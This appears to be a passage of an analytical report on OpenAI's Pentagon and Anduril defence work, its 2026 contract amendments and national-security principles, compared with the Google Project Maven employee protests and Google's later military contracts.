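OpenAI's answer to this worry was mainly technical. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, at the "edge", and that it was not supplying one. This rules out an OpenAI model inside a drone, but not obviously one in a data centre that picks targets and sends them to the drone. Bloomberg noted that cloud networks can run automated decision-making, although they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. Anthropic's team had considered a cloud-only compromise but found the line between cloud and edge too blurred to be useful, according to Hvylya, citing a report in The Atlantic.

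If running only in the cloud is what makes a military deployment safe, as the argument holds, then the Anduril project's drone-defence models should run there too. But those models have perhaps the best reason to run on hardware in the field.

OpenAI announced an amendment to its Pentagon contract on 2 March, after critics objected to the terms. The added wording bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The new wording does not mention autonomous weapons (KQ2) or limit offensive use. A day later, the two sides had reportedly not signed the amendment (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026).

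### The July 2026 principles

In December 2024, OpenAI executives sought to reassure employees by describing the Anduril work as "defensive". On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published principles for its national security work in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, and said they applied to existing partnerships as well as new ones. OpenAI came close to conceding the employees' point by rejecting "a categorical distinction between offense and defense" as the right line. It reasoned that the same capability can count as either, depending on its purpose, context and intended effects.

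OpenAI replaced the distinction with a test of human judgment and accountability, rather than concluding that it should stay out of military work. The principles do not rule out targeting, but systems that automate much of it get closer scrutiny. People must make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints, but they do not have to approve every action. A counter-drone system that fires by itself at any drone inside a base's perimeter could pass this test, and apparently an offensive system with similarly tight limits could too.

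The change has some merit. A limit by purpose excludes little, as the launch-site case shows, and a rule about human control at least addresses the moment when someone uses force. But the employees wanted to know what the technology would be used against, and the principles mostly concern who decides to use force.

The principles go further than the executives did in 2024 in addressing the employees' other objection, about authoritarian allies. OpenAI wrote that being an ally "is not enough on its own" and that it would also weigh democratic governance and human rights, though this wording still allows it to work with an undemocratic ally.

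### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published contract documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that rarely refuse requests. The phrase appears in a version of the 2025 contract labelled P00003. A separate page signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with that label.

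OpenAI said it had never accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, called the document an early draft and said the Pentagon had removed the wording at OpenAI's request. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said some days after that that it was not the final version. The lawyer promised the correct version but gave no firm date. A Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase was in no "active" contract, which leaves open whether it was in an earlier one.

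There are reasons to doubt the explanation. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The 27 February version has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of that section's text. But OpenAI's denial was specific and complete, and agencies do release the wrong papers by mistake. The evidence does not show that OpenAI agreed to the phrase.

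The episode does show what the Pentagon wanted, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the Pentagon. This is good evidence for the premise that the customer has reasons to extend the technology's use. If OpenAI's account is right, the episode also supports the reply about contracts, because the Pentagon dropped a term after a supplier objected to it.

### Wider work and the Anduril limit

OpenAI's military work widened after December 2024. It began with helping operators spot drones and grew to include prototypes for "warfighting", a part in controlling drone swarms, and work on classified networks open to all lawful uses. Under the 27 February amendment, the Pentagon can also station OpenAI's engineers with its combatant commands, which run US military operations. In November 2026 the company hired Dan Driscoll, who as Army secretary had promoted cheap battlefield drones (Rogelberg, 2026,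 *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*).

There is no public evidence that anyone broke the limit on the Anduril project. The later work came through other agreements with their own terms, so OpenAI could have kept every promise it made about Anduril while selling the Pentagon much broader access elsewhere. The later contracts matter a good deal to an employee who took "purely defensive" as a description of where the company was heading, but not to one who cared only about the Anduril project.

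There also seems to be no public report of what the project produced. Anduril's counter-drone business grew. In October 2025 the Army chose the company for counter-drone fire control, the part of a system that directs weapons at a target (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). Munoz reported that the Army also picked Lattice to connect the counter-drone part of its battle command system. OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025) says Lattice has directed live-fire interceptions. None of these accounts mentions OpenAI. Rogelberg mentions the partnership only as something that began in 2024.

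The companies may have dropped the project, kept it secret, or built the results into Lattice without advertising them. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that they dropped it, because OpenAI's government work can be easy to miss. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the company's $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, went largely unnoticed. Seeing the official record requires logging in to a government website.

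## Comparison with the Project Maven protests at Google

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is probably the best-known case of employees getting a technology company to give up military work. Like the Anduril partnership, Project Maven involved software meant to help people interpret sensor data.

### What Google supplied and how staff learned of it

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. According to Conger and Cameron in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Pentagon wanted software that could identify vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories and track individuals as they came and went.

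Google joined that September on an 18-month contract, according to ITPro Today's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018). It supplied tools from TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified footage. A Google spokesperson said the technology flagged images for humans to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". TensorFlow is open source, so the Pentagon could have used it without Google's agreement, though Google could have withheld its engineers' help.

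Many Google employees learned of Project Maven only in late February 2018, when information about it appeared on an internal mailing list. Conger and Cameron broke the story in March. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises a study of corporate governance that treats the campaign as a collaboration between workers and the media. Workers leaked information about Maven, then signed an open letter after the press reported it.

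### The letter, the resignations and Google's concession

In the letter, employees told Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the company "should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy against military work. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that by 4 April the letter had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. In May, Gizmodo (2018) put the figure at nearly 4,000 and reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (Firstpost, 2018), a Reuters story, reported over 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations by 1 June. More than 700 people had joined an internal group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, and some were planning a public rally.

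Google had told staff that Maven was "only" a $9 million project. Leaked messages then showed that senior executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defence contracts, as The Intercept (2019) recalled. The leaks gave employees a reason to distrust what managers told them, whatever their views on drones.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that there would be no follow-on contract. She described the backlash as bad for the company, according to people at the meeting cited in Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018). Six days later Google published its AI principles, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In them, Google also said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity,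 training, and search and rescue.

The Google employees got less than they had asked for. Google continued the contract until March 2019 because it "honors its contracts", as Greene wrote in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018), and it refused only some kinds of military work. The Pentagon kept the project, and another company took over Google's part. That company ran some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers, according to an email from Kent Walker, a senior vice president at Google, that The Intercept reported on. But Google did become more cautious for a while. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) records that in October 2018 it also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

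### Google's military work since the pledge

Google removed the pledge on weapons from its published principles on 4 February 2025. According to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. OpenAI's executives had made much the same argument to their staff two months earlier.

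In 2024, before Google changed its principles, nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter calling on the company to drop its contracts with military organisations, TIME reported. They considered the contracts a violation of Google's own rules.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Hundreds of its AI researchers had asked Pichai to refuse, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They argued in a letter that Google could guarantee it would not become associated with serious harm only by rejecting all classified work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter had close to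 600 signatures when news of the likely deal leaked and about 1,000 by early May, but that Google went ahead and told staff it "proudly" worked with the US military.

The contract says Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI added that if a technical safeguard blocked a lawful use the government wanted, Google would have to remove it.

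Opposition has continued, and Google has shown no sign of reconsidering. In May, DeepMind's British staff asked the company to recognise two unions, whose aims include ending the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military (Space War, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). In June, a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had drafted contract limits that Google could have proposed, and in July he described the failed effort in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on AI for electricity grids, left in October (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

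### Maven and the Anduril deal side by side

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use objected to | Analysis of drone footage, which could help with targeting | Counter-drone systems, and other uses that might follow |
| Demand | Cancel the contract and adopt a policy against military work | More transparency, and an account of how OpenAI would limit the technology's use |
| Form of protest | Open letter, internal campaign group, leaks, resignations | Messages on an internal forum, which somebody leaked |
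| Number involved | Over 4,600 signatures, at least 13 resignations | "Some" employees, no known resignations |
| Result | No renewal, and a pledge on weapons that lasted until 2025 | Replies from executives, and no known change to the deal |

Differences between the two cases make it hard to call Maven a success and the OpenAI objections a failure. No report shows OpenAI's employees collectively asking the company to cancel anything. They asked questions and made complaints, which a company can answer without changing its plans. Google's employees also kept up their campaign for about three months, whereas the known exchange at OpenAI was over within days. Google could also leave easily by not renewing its contract when it expired, while OpenAI and Anduril announced no end date for their partnership.

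So there are two things to explain: why OpenAI's staff did not escalate, and why Google gave way when its staff did.

### Four explanations, and a fifth

Surveys suggest that many people find it easier to accept shooting down drones than using drones to watch people. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of 160 AI professionals at US companies, conducted for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). About 40 per cent said that a defensive application would make them more willing to work on a Pentagon project. The research organisation RAND later asked 1,178 software engineers about intercepting unmanned weapons by force, a use very close to the Anduril project. In a comparison of the two surveys, CSET lists this among the protective and non-battlefield uses with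 which RAND's respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable".

Willingness to protest also varies with how the technology would be used. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 29 per cent of the machine-learning researchers asked about lethal autonomous weapons said they would join a public protest against such work, compared with 13 per cent for surveillance and 3 per cent for logistics.

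The defensive label can't explain the different reactions, because Google also called its work non-offensive and said it would save lives, and thousands of employees still signed the letter. The actual use may have mattered. Maven's software searched for people and vehicles on the ground, and Shane and Wakabayashi noted that it could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Most of OpenAI's staff may have concluded that the Anduril project really was defensive. But the employees who spoke up doubted that it would stay that way, and a survey question about intercepting drones would not address that doubt.

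Another explanation is that rivals, including Anthropic, had already taken military work by the time OpenAI did. Employees who objected could not easily argue that OpenAI was departing from industry practice, and those who wanted to leave had fewer alternative employers.

But Google's employees had rejected this argument in 2018. They wrote that participation by Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", because Google's motto and reach into people's lives set it apart, according to Engadget's *Google employees petition CEO to drop out of Pentagon AI project*. Aiken and colleagues recount that some Microsoft employees asked their company to drop its bid for JEDI that year. Microsoft refused, and won the contract in 2019. The two companies faced similar competition in the same year but responded to their staff in opposite ways, so competition alone cannot explain how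 a company responds.

The example of rivals may matter more now than it did in 2024, because companies have seen what can happen if they refuse the Pentagon's terms. After Anthropic did so in 2026, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google can cite that case, as Nolan noted, but OpenAI could not have done so in December 2024.

Letting staff argue internally did not prevent resignations at Google. Greene and others hosted several sessions on Maven with speakers on both sides, according to Gizmodo, but one employee who left said they had grown less and less impressed with how the company treated people's concerns. Internal debate may still have helped defuse the objections at OpenAI, since an employee who has had a quick reply from an executive may feel less need to organise a petition.

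If debate helped OpenAI, the timing was probably the reason. Google's staff were arguing about a contract that the company had signed months earlier without telling most of them. Managers promised an ethics policy within weeks, but it had not appeared by mid-May. OpenAI announced its deal publicly, so employees had no secret contract to expose. Openness does not always prevent protest, though, and secrecy seems to have kept the protest over Google's 2026 deal small. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the 2026 deal felt as if it had been done "in the dark" and that many colleagues did not know about it.

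The fourth explanation, that attitudes to defence work had changed by 2024, is plausible but has little support in the surveys. In spring 2020, two years after Maven, Aiken and colleagues found that 38 per cent of respondents felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Either opinion had shifted very fast since Maven or the objectors had been a minority all along. The second seems more likely, since the 4,600 signatories at Google were a small part of a workforce in the tens of thousands.

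Neither survey is strong evidence about the whole industry. Aiken and colleagues received replies from only 4 per cent of the people they contacted, and warned that respondents' views might differ from those of non-respondents. RAND's response rate was about 1 per cent. The averages also obscure real opposition to some uses. At least a third of RAND's respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. Showing that views had changed by 2024 would require asking similar people the same questions again.

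The bargaining power of staff has changed more clearly. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told *Fortune* that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees, and that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and closed its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), based on interviews with people organising in the industry, found that most campaigns put pay and job security first. Many of those who also wanted to organise against military work drew inspiration from the Maven protests but recognised the risk of retaliation.

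This explanation fits Google in 2026 better than OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI was growing, and its researchers were among the most sought-after in the industry. They probably had more leverage than Google's staff did in 2018, but there is no sign that they tried to use it.

Maven may also be a poor baseline, because employee protests against government work often fail. *Activism by the AI Community* contrasts it with campaigns against contracts with US immigration agencies, which had no clear success. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists it alongside Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google and Amazon have kept despite continuing protests. Maven was worth far less to Google at the time and was about to expire, so Google had little to lose by conceding, and close press coverage would have made refusing embarrassing. Executives had hoped for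 $250 million a year, which complicates this account, but Google could give up Maven in June 2018 and still pursue JEDI, as it did until October.

### OpenAI's staff and the 2026 Pentagon contract

OpenAI's employees went much further in February and March 2026, during the dispute over the Pentagon's terms for classified work. Ninety-six signed an open letter, several researchers publicly criticised the company's agreement under their own names, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics employee, resigned. Altman admitted that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI announced an amendment to the contract three days after making the agreement.

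OpenAI gave way faster than Google, which had taken about three months over Maven, but it is very hard to say whose pressure moved the company. Within the same few days, staff were objecting, customers were leaving ChatGPT for Claude, and outside lawyers were criticizing the published clauses. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a protest by about three dozen people outside OpenAI's headquarters. That protest could not have caused the first amendment, because it took place on 3 March, a day after OpenAI announced the change.

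In a leaked memo, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because "they cared about placating employees", while Anthropic cared about preventing abuses. Amodei was guessing at a competitor's motives during a bitter dispute, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. If he was right, employees did influence OpenAI's decision, but safeguards chosen to reassure them might do little to restrain the Pentagon.

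The amendment's content doesn't show which pressure was decisive either. Critics inside and outside the company had worried about both surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the new wording dealt only with surveillance. Perhaps that was the issue that made most customers feel personally threatened, or perhaps it was the one on which the Pentagon was most willing to compromise.

A few weeks later, about 1,000 Google employees opposed a contract that, on the available evidence, had weaker limits than OpenAI's, and Google is not known to have changed it. Google is a much bigger company, so the larger number of signatures may represent a smaller share of its staff. The public also paid far less attention to Google's deal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan it was "disappointing" that the deal had not prompted the same debate. The contrast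 suggests that much of the pressure on OpenAI came from customers and outside critics, and that employees are most effective when their objections reach people whom the company also needs to please. Maven fits this pattern, since Greene reportedly cited the damage the backlash had done to the company.

Employees may still have influence that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI reportedly held listening sessions with them for the national security principles it published in July 2026, but it has not said what employees asked for or what it changed as a result.
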